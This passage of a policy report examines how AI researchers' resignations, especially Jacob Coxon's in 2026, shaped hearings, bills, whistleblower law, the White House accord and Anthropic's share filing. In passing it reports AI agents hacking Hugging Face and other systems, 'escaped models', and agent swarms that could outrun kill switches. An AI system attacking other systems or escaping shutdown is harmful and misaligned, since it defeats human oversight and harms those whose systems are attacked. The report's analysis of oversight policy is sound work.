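Kwon also wrote that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. This made the promise harder to check, and OpenAI could meet it by counting work done elsewhere even if it refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, as former staff said it had. On share sales, he repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, which left open whether it could stop a critic from selling them.

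The senators also asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next major model before release. Altman posted that the company had been working on such an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, and by mid-September the institute had announced deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The senators may have sped up OpenAI's agreement, but Altman's wording suggests that talks were already under way. Senator Grassley, a Republican, separately pressed OpenAI that summer for copies of its employment agreements (Grassley, 2024).

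### The hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, told the four that they had all left AI companies over concerns about safety, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. That description was loose, since Google had fired Mitchell, and Toner had lost her board seat in a power struggle. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, in effect treated their testimony as a costly signal. He said he valued it because executives who came to the subcommittee with rosy predictions always seemed to have a large financial interest in them, and these witnesses had less of one.

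Blumenthal read out part of Leike's resignation post and asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, said OpenAI was not ready for models that could help novices create biological weapons. He said its staff would first have to prevent such a model from being stolen, then find a way to offer it to the public without users being able to prompt it into giving dangerous help.

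The senators also drew conclusions from team closures. Harris testified that the two safety teams he had belonged to at Meta no longer existed, and Blumenthal replied that investment in such teams was the measure of a company's commitment. Mitchell gave a reason to doubt that measure when she said that companies find it helpful to have safety teams so that they can tell senators about them, but usually leave those teams out of critical decisions.

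Hawley asked Toner about Altman's earlier assurance to senators that OpenAI tests each new system extensively and brings in outside experts before releasing it. Toner said those words could accurately describe what the company does, but that the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. She noted that OpenAI had reassigned the respected expert it had hired to run its preparedness work, and she worried about what this meant for his team's influence.

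Senators also used the hearing to promote bills that had little to do with the witnesses' departures, on subjects such as faked election videos and online privacy. Congress did not enact Blumenthal and Hawley's own plan, which would have required companies to have a licence for high-risk AI development and an independent body to oversee them.

### Congress after Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September 2026. By Friday, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, the reaction was broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI.

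| Politician | Response | Main use of the resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Found Coxon's posts highly concerning and mentioned a bill he was working on | Evidence about the technology, and an occasion for an existing bill |
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | Said that AI's own builders admit it could threaten humanity, and promised a bill to ban superintelligence | Evidence about the technology, and an occasion for an existing plan |
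| Ted Lieu, Democratic representative | Urged Congress to pass his "kill switch" bill | Occasion for an existing bill |
| Lori Trahan, Democratic representative | Listed resignations alongside escaped models and racing companies | Evidence about AI companies in general |
| Chris Murphy, Democratic senator | Said companies were in a blind race that regulation could solve | Evidence about AI companies in general |
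| Anna Paulina Luna, Republican representative | Asked for a special House session on AI | Evidence about the technology |
| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Asked for a vote on their bill, citing attacks by AI agents | Occasion for an existing bill, with little reliance on the resignation |

None of them used the resignation mainly as evidence about Anthropic, the company Coxon had just left. This was partly because he accused both of his employers of irresponsibility without describing a specific lapse that a senator could ask about. In 2024, departing staff had given senators a percentage and a contract to ask about. The letters Hawley and Blumenthal sent the week Coxon resigned went to OpenAI and were about what its agents had done, including the attack on Hugging Face.

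Cruz said on the television show *The View* that Coxon's posts reminded him of when he asked Elon Musk how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and Musk answered 10–20%. Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for his bill, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The joke implies that he thought the case was already overwhelming.

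Lieu agreed with Coxon about the danger, but Coxon doubted Lieu's remedy. Mint reports that Coxon expected kill switch laws to become obsolete soon. He thought a switch would probably work on many AI systems for now, but that a swarm of agents might before long spread across the internet, out of its reach. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on 13 September, he suggested letting the leading companies regulate themselves while Congress worked out a lasting framework.

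Hawley and Blumenthal made their push for a vote on 15 September. Their bill would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI. In a letter quoted in Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they wrote that hacking by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such systems could do. They had good reason to cite the hacking, because an attack that has already happened is better evidence for a testing programme than a researcher's fears.

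### The sceptics

Donald Trump dismissed the warnings. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen, and that whoever wins AI wins. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Trump meant this as a reason to ignore them, but under signalling theory it is a reason to take them seriously, because people are unlikely to ask for rules that would ruin them unless they mean it.

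House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection was more careful. He said on *Meet the Press* that AI needed some guardrails but was not an issue to "rush into", because the United States could not afford to lose its edge over China. Dario Amodei had expressed a similar worry the day before, in the essay that called for a slowdown. He wrote that China could become geopolitically dominant if American companies held back and it did not. Coxon's doubts about kill switches also suggest that a hurried law could quickly go out of date.

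Some Democrats were sceptical too. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who come to the lawmaker with such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This view doesn't imply that Coxon was insincere.

Pete Buttigieg, a former transport secretary, replied to Johnson by asking what Republican leaders had been doing all this time. The question was fair, because John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced the first version of their AI safety bill in November 2023. Fear of haste can justify spending a few more months on a law, but it doesn't adequately explain nearly three years without one.

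### Reactions in Britain

The day after Coxon resigned, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI in the House of Commons. He raised a separate matter, a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help protect the country, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

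Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded to the researchers' warnings by writing to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, calling for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. Jones acknowledged that some people saw the warnings as hype ahead of the companies' public share sales, but he avoided having to decide how reliable the warnings were by arguing that governments had to step in "either way".

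On 11 September the UK government rejected proposals for a legal power to shut down an AI system in an emergency. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had proposed such a power earlier that month in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

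Reports of the resignation also mentioned that Burnham had given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already congratulated Narayan on the new role on 4 September, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), though readers could have taken the move for a response to Coxon. She also asked in the letter whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after the Hugging Face attack.

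Onwurah's letter also contains a rare example of a lawmaker reacting to a hire. Anthropic had hired Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, for a global lobbying job. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, but she did not mention the company's reputation for safety.

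Parliament later invited Coxon to give evidence, according to *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026). Government policy still consisted of testing and diplomacy. In a written answer of 3 December, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), the Foreign Office said that Burnham had called for international agreement on four guardrails and would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. These plans to negotiate place no new duty on any company.

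### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House. Trump then signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of checks:

- Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their frontier models during training and use.
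- An internal team confirms that these controls work.
- An outside auditor assesses them.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties or means of enforcement, and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company grading only its own.

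The text allows for Congress to turn the four steps into law later. Congress had not done so by 4 December, when the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary.

### What became of the bills

Politicians promoted at least eight federal proposals on frontier AI in the weeks around Coxon's resignation.

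| Proposal | First made public | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Thune and Klobuchar's bill, under revision with Cruz | November 2023 | In draft, makes companies legally responsible for reducing harms from their models |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | 2025 | Creates a testing programme in the Department of Energy |
| Frontier Act (Jay Obernolte and Trahan) | 23 July 2026 | Requires audits, and lets the government suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
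| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | 23 July 2026 | Requires developers to be able to shut down advanced systems |
| Sanders and Greg Casar's ban | 3 September 2026 | Bans superintelligence permanently and pauses advanced AI |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler) | 9 September 2026 | Orders federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| John Kennedy's bill | Mid-September 2026 | Provides for an AI kill switch |
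| Hawley's liability bill | 29 September 2026 | Makes companies liable for reckless design of AI agents |

None of these had become law by early December. Stanciuc's article of 15 September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026), was originally titled *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

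The lack of a law by December is partly due to the calendar. When Coxon resigned, the House had only four working days left before a six-week break for the elections. Almost nothing could have got a major bill through Congress in that time, so the lack of a law is weak evidence that the resignation had no effect.

The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with Trump still in the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

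The Democrats have not yet agreed who should write those rules. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI the week Coxon resigned, and Senator John Hickenlooper took up the idea in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Cruz also opposes taking AI away from existing committees, but he told WFTV that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

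Congress has continued to hear from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, was one of five witnesses at Hawley's 30 September hearing on attacks by AI agents. Altman declined to attend, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before. Senators can thus hear from a former employee when the chief executive stays away, but that person's knowledge of the company may be out of date.

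### Did the resignation change policy?

Some journalists gave Coxon a great deal of credit. The News International, in *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), wrote that his post had led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to join the same legislation. If this means the bill by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz, the timing doesn't support the claim. The Korea Times reports that Thune was already working on the bill in July and said then that he had been for some time.

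The eight proposals are weak evidence that Coxon's resignation changed policy by itself. Stronger evidence would be new proposals that answered his warning, or opponents of regulation who changed their minds. Five of the eight were public before he resigned. Gottheimer and Lawler announced theirs the day after, but cited the Hugging Face attack, and Hawley's liability bill is also about hacking by agents. Kennedy's bill is the most likely to be a response to Coxon, though Congress had been discussing kill switches since July.

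Trump moved further than anyone else, from calling the danger a hoax on 14 September to signing a safety accord 15 days later. The resignation may have contributed. On the programme where Coxon also appeared, Johnson announced that he would summon the companies to "one big meeting", and the White House meeting followed. But Johnson was also responding to the chief executives, who had called for a slowdown the day before without, in his view, explaining how it would work. The accord also fitted Trump's existing preference for self-policing. It requires companies to stop their models from hacking other systems, which reflects that summer's attacks. None of its four layers gives employees a new way to raise concerns.

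Coxon might also have influenced policy indirectly, by prompting Amodei's call for a slowdown four days later. Altman's reply to Amodei suggests that the debate was already under way, at least at OpenAI, where he said pacing had been a main topic "in recent weeks". Anthropic could settle whether this was also true there by disclosing when Amodei began the essay.

On 9 September, that same week, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The state's legislature had to pass the bill before Newsom could sign it, so the law was probably not a response to Coxon, despite the timing.

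The best-supported effect is on attention. The resignation drew in politicians who had said little about AI and gave sponsors of neglected bills a chance to promote them. Researchers could use congressional records to check whether this attention turned into support. They could count how many members signed on to the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in the weeks before and after 8 September, and compare any rise with the one that followed the reports on the Hugging Face attack in August. They would still have trouble separating Coxon's influence from Amodei's, because the two were only four days apart.

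## Staff changes in law, in court and in securities filings

Politicians can cite a resignation without checking it, but regulators and courts work mostly from documents, testimony and formal reports. What they learn from departing staff therefore depends on what those people are legally free to disclose. Until May 2024, many former OpenAI employees could not criticise the company without risking most of their savings.

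### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of the company's future profits. When employees left, it sent them a release, a contract in which they gave up legal claims against the company. The release contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, and signers could not reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose units that had already vested. Some had only seven days to deal with the paperwork.

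OpenAI could also punish critics through the share sales that senators asked about that summer. Holders cannot sell their units on a stock exchange, so they have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, and the documents let OpenAI decide who could take part. It could therefore let a critic keep their units but prevent them from selling.

The secrecy clause kept the terms hidden for years because people who had signed could not warn anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo could speak because he had refused to sign. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. On 22 May Vox published further documents, including papers from April 2023 that set up the company holding the units. Sam Altman had signed the April papers, which included powers to cancel units. His signature makes it harder to accept that he had not known about the threat, though a chief executive may sign papers without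 reading every clause.

On 23 May OpenAI withdrew the threat and released most former employees from the agreements. Its defence that it had never cancelled anyone's units proves little, because it had no reason to cancel the units of people who stayed quiet.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Outsiders therefore had less reason than they thought to be reassured by the lack of criticism from former staff of either company.

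### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, and four of those still worked there and signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Laws that protect whistleblowers did not solve the problem, in their view, because those laws mainly cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to do four things:

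- Stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics through their shares.
- Set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let staff voice concerns about risk in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

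The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee who decides alone that the other channels have failed might publish something that helps hackers or competitors, and the company can't undo the disclosure. But without some right to go public, a company could ignore every internal report and still count on employees to stay silent. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. It published its policy on raising concerns that October.

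In July 2024 the Washington Post published a letter in which whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to investigate OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the company had required staff to seek its permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays to whistleblowers. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

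The rule covers private companies as well as public ones. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its exit documents. The SEC announced no penalty against OpenAI in the following year, but it usually keeps investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of what it found.

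Even a successful complaint would have left a large gap in whistleblower protection, because the SEC's rule covers only people who report possible securities violations, such as lying to investors. If a researcher thinks a model is dangerous but the company has told its investors the truth about it, the researcher has no securities violation to report.

### Who may report what to whom

California, New York and Congress have each taken up the problem, with different results.

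| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate | In force since 1 January 2026 |
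| New York's RAISE Act | No one directly, though the state's labour law protects employees, former employees and contractors | Under the labour law, illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Signed in December 2025, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security gap that could let someone steal AI technology | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers | A bill since May 2025, not enacted |

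SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who reports such a risk needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose it. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them every month on its response, and inform its directors every quarter.

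SB 53 also helps employees who sue. Once they show that their report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report. This would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak and his two colleagues. The act would protect a safety researcher who took evidence of a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, but not one who gave the same evidence to a journalist.

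The act would have been of little help to Jacob Coxon. As a pretraining researcher, he probably did not count as a covered employee until his last week. He also spoke to the public, and the danger he described came from the race across the whole industry. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees, but mainly when they report lawbreaking.

Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill would go further. It would let staff take concerns to Congress and would cover security gaps like the one William Saunders alleged at OpenAI, even if the gaps broke no law. Staff could complain to the Department of Labor, and then go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Employers could not make staff waive these rights by contract. OpenAI had tried to get staff to give up such rights by other means in its exit documents. Like the other pending federal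 bills, this bill will lapse in early January 2027.

The two state acts and the federal bill do not require a company to disclose that safety staff have left, or how many it employs. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, but they can describe a process without revealing how many people carry it out. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual, anonymised summary of reports from covered employees. The summary will give outsiders their first official figures on concerns raised by employees, but they probably won't be able to tell which company the reports are about.

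American securities law comes closer to requiring disclosure of departures. A public company must announce within four business days that a director or one of its top executives is leaving. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. The rule would not normally cover a head of safety. If it were extended to that job, outsiders would learn promptly about changes like Aleksander Mądry's unannounced transfer at OpenAI in 2024.

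### The EU's code of practice

The European Union deals with safety staff more directly. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers what the EU calls systemic risks, including the main frontier risks.

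Signatories promise to define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the company. The code divides the work into overseeing how the company handles risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate. The board must oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If OpenAI repeated its dispute with the Superalignment team over chips today, it could be breaking a commitment to a regulator as well as a promise in a blog post. But the code sets no minimum for these resources, so the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would have to judge what was appropriate.

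The code also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume is good enough, in which at least one senior executive supports and monitors risk management and is not also responsible for research or product development. OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026 put safety under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. That doesn't put OpenAI in breach, since it could give the monitoring job to another executive or show that a different arrangement works as well. But the code evidently reflects a worry about such joint roles that the critics share.

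Companies also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions, surveying them anonymously to check that they feel able to raise concerns, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. A company can choose among these examples, and it does not have to publish its survey results.

The AI Office can check much of this from documents. A signatory must send the office an unredacted copy of its safety framework, including how it allocates responsibility, within five business days of adopting or changing the framework. Each new version needs a record of what changed and why. A reorganisation that moves these responsibilities should therefore appear in the documents, even if the public never sees them. One researcher's resignation would not appear unless that person held a role named in the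 framework.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can compare what a company wrote about its resources with the company's internal records, which no journalist could do. The AI Office accepts anonymous tips. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, protects former workers and sometimes people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report. It may not help a researcher in San Francisco much, because the protection comes through the national laws of EU countries.

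### Former staff in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given it money. Twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell, offered the court a brief in April 2025. They argued that control by a nonprofit was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used this structure to recruit people like them. Former employees are good witnesses to what OpenAI told recruits, but weaker ones to what its founders had agreed with Musk years earlier.

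At the trial in spring 2026, Musk's lawyers used Campbell's testimony to argue that OpenAI had drifted from its mission. She said people often talked about AGI and safety when she joined, but the company later focused more on products. She left after OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team. She also brought up Microsoft's unapproved use of GPT-4 in India. She did not think that model was very dangerous, but she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful.

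OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that building AGI takes a lot of money, which supported their case for a commercial arm. She also conceded that she thought OpenAI handled safety better than xAI, Musk's AI company, though she admitted this opinion was speculative. That answer made her testimony less useful to Musk, although it did not refute anything she had said about OpenAI. Journalists reporting a resignation seldom ask what the departing employee thinks of competitors.

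In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had neglected safety, and testimony about the 2024 departures could hardly have helped Musk show that he had sued in time. People who cite the verdict as clearing OpenAI's safety record, or the testimony as proving the opposite, are claiming more than the court decided.

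### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more power over OpenAI's structure than Musk did, because they supervise charities in the states where its nonprofit is based and incorporated. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company, which it said would help it raise the money its mission required. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. In April 2025 the open letter *Not For Private Gain*, signed by a group that included about ten former employees, urged the attorneys general to stop the plan, arguing that investors' interests would replace a legal duty to the public.

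OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after what it described as discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general. Former staff may have influenced the decision, but so may Musk's lawsuit and the many charities and academics who objected. When the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about safety that September, they emphasised the deaths of people who had used its chatbot. It is more natural for a state official to act on deaths than on a resignation, because deaths are harm that has already happened to people the official is supposed to protect.

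Both attorneys general let OpenAI's revised plan go ahead in October 2025, on conditions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission in decisions on safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. These terms respond to the former employees' main argument, which was about who controls OpenAI. They set no minimum number of safety staff and don't require the company to announce departures. The attorneys general are relying on the committee, which still depends on the company's staff to tell it when something is wrong.

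### Anthropic's S-1

Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement called a Form S-1 with the SEC. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risk factors, which are things that could hurt an investment. SpaceX's risk factors filled 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

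Anthropic warns in its S-1 that it may be unable to retain key staff, which Boston 25 News counts among the mundane risks. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so most individual departures would not matter to an investor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an exception. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls Amodei's reputation one of the most notable risks in the filing.

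The filing also lists employees as a possible security risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that spies might take jobs at the company under false identities, or that outsiders might press staff to hand over sensitive data. Companies have good reason to guard against both, but strict secrecy can also make it harder for an honest employee to show outsiders evidence of danger.

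The most relevant passage on dissent, quoted by Nolan, acknowledges that concern about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" exists even "within our organization". Coxon and two colleagues who stayed had said as much in public seven weeks earlier (Fortune, 2026). The passage doesn't show how many employees are worried or how senior they are. It also doesn't distinguish fear of AI in general, which many of Anthropic's most loyal employees would probably admit to, from criticism of the company.

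Anthropic's IPO filing presents its reputation for safety as a liability as well as an asset. The company says that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that an earlier draft warned that disputes with the government could lower current and prospective employees' opinion of Anthropic. Coxon had left over the opposite worry, that Anthropic was racing along with everyone else. The company could therefore lose some recruits if it resists the government and others if it keeps up with its competitors.

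The document is more informative about formal power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, while one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Employees who are not founders receive a class of share that lets them vote on a few limited questions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the number each person gets depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees therefore have a formal say in an important safeguard, which they might use to weaken the trust or to defend it.

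Anthropic has revised the filing several times. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), the amendment of 2 November added text on AI safety and filled in most of the missing financial figures. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. New wording about safety or staff need not mean anything changed inside the company. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, companies often revise their risk factors because SEC staff ask for more detail, and sometimes because of new events or a management decision. Comparing the June draft with the October filing would show whether the words about concern inside Anthropic were there before Coxon left.

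### Why risk factors are weak evidence of safety

Companies have to disclose material risks, and investors can sue if a registration statement leaves out something important. Lawyers therefore tend to include any danger that might later matter. Companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida cited by CBS News. A warning about losing key staff is close to standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98% of careless AI companies and 95% of careful ones would include it. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that a company was careless should raise that estimate only to 31% after reading the warning.

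The State of AI, a news site, argues for taking the warnings more seriously. Talking about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic, because it set the company apart from its competitors. In a prospectus, the company gives the same warning to prospective investors and can be held legally liable for it. This is a good reason to believe that Anthropic's managers consider the risk real, but weak evidence of how well they handle it, because the law gives careful and careless companies much the same incentive to warn.

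Risk factors are also about harm to investors. Anthropic says that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulation, damage to its reputation and harm to its business. An ignored safety team would matter to shareholders mainly if ignoring it led to a lawsuit, a scandal or lost customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus for the public.

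The SEC doesn't fill this gap. Its staff may ask for clearer disclosure, but they do not inspect a company's models or ask its safety researchers whether managers listen to them. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety, because the company wants to look like a normal business. The legal pressure to disclose encourages the opposite, and an outsider can't tell from the wording whether commercial or legal concerns shaped a particular sentence.

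Statements of present fact are more useful than warnings about what "could" happen. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". That statement bears directly on how much the company still depends on its human safety staff, and investors could sue if it were false. American courts have allowed investors to sue over warnings that present a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true, as a federal appeals court did in a case against Facebook in 2023. Outsiders can check whether a risk has already come true by comparing a company's warnings with its incident reports and with what former employees have disclosed.

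## What polls, attention data and message tests show about the public

Far more people saw Jacob Coxon's resignation post than will ever read Anthropic's registration statement. The size of that audience doesn't show how many people believed the post or changed their minds because of it, though politicians and journalists took the figure as a sign that the public had become alarmed about AI. The evidence on who saw the post, who believed it and who changed their minds differs greatly in quality.

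### How far the resignation posts spread

Coxon's audience was much larger than those of earlier leavers. Lichtenberg gives view counts for Coxon, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gives a later total for Coxon, from about a day and a half after he posted, and Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* gives one from the following week.

| Post on X | Company the person left | Reported views |
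|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic | 142 million in about 36 hours, and over 170 million by the next week |

X counts repeat views by the same person, so the post's 170 million views came from fewer people. Lichtenberg at one point describes the views as "over 100 million accounts" and presents them as evidence that the country was ready for the message. But the total also includes users who scrolled past the post or thought it was nonsense.

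The post had reached most of its first week's audience before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September, so his essay can't explain the spread. Television and celebrities then carried the story further. Coxon gave interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News, the musician Sheryl Crow mentioned the resignation on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction, according to Understanding AI.

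Search data would be a better guide to curiosity than post views, because people choose to search but can see a post without wanting to. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined searches after earlier warnings, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction signed by the heads of the leading companies. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. The same data for September 2026 would show whether Coxon's readers wanted to know more.

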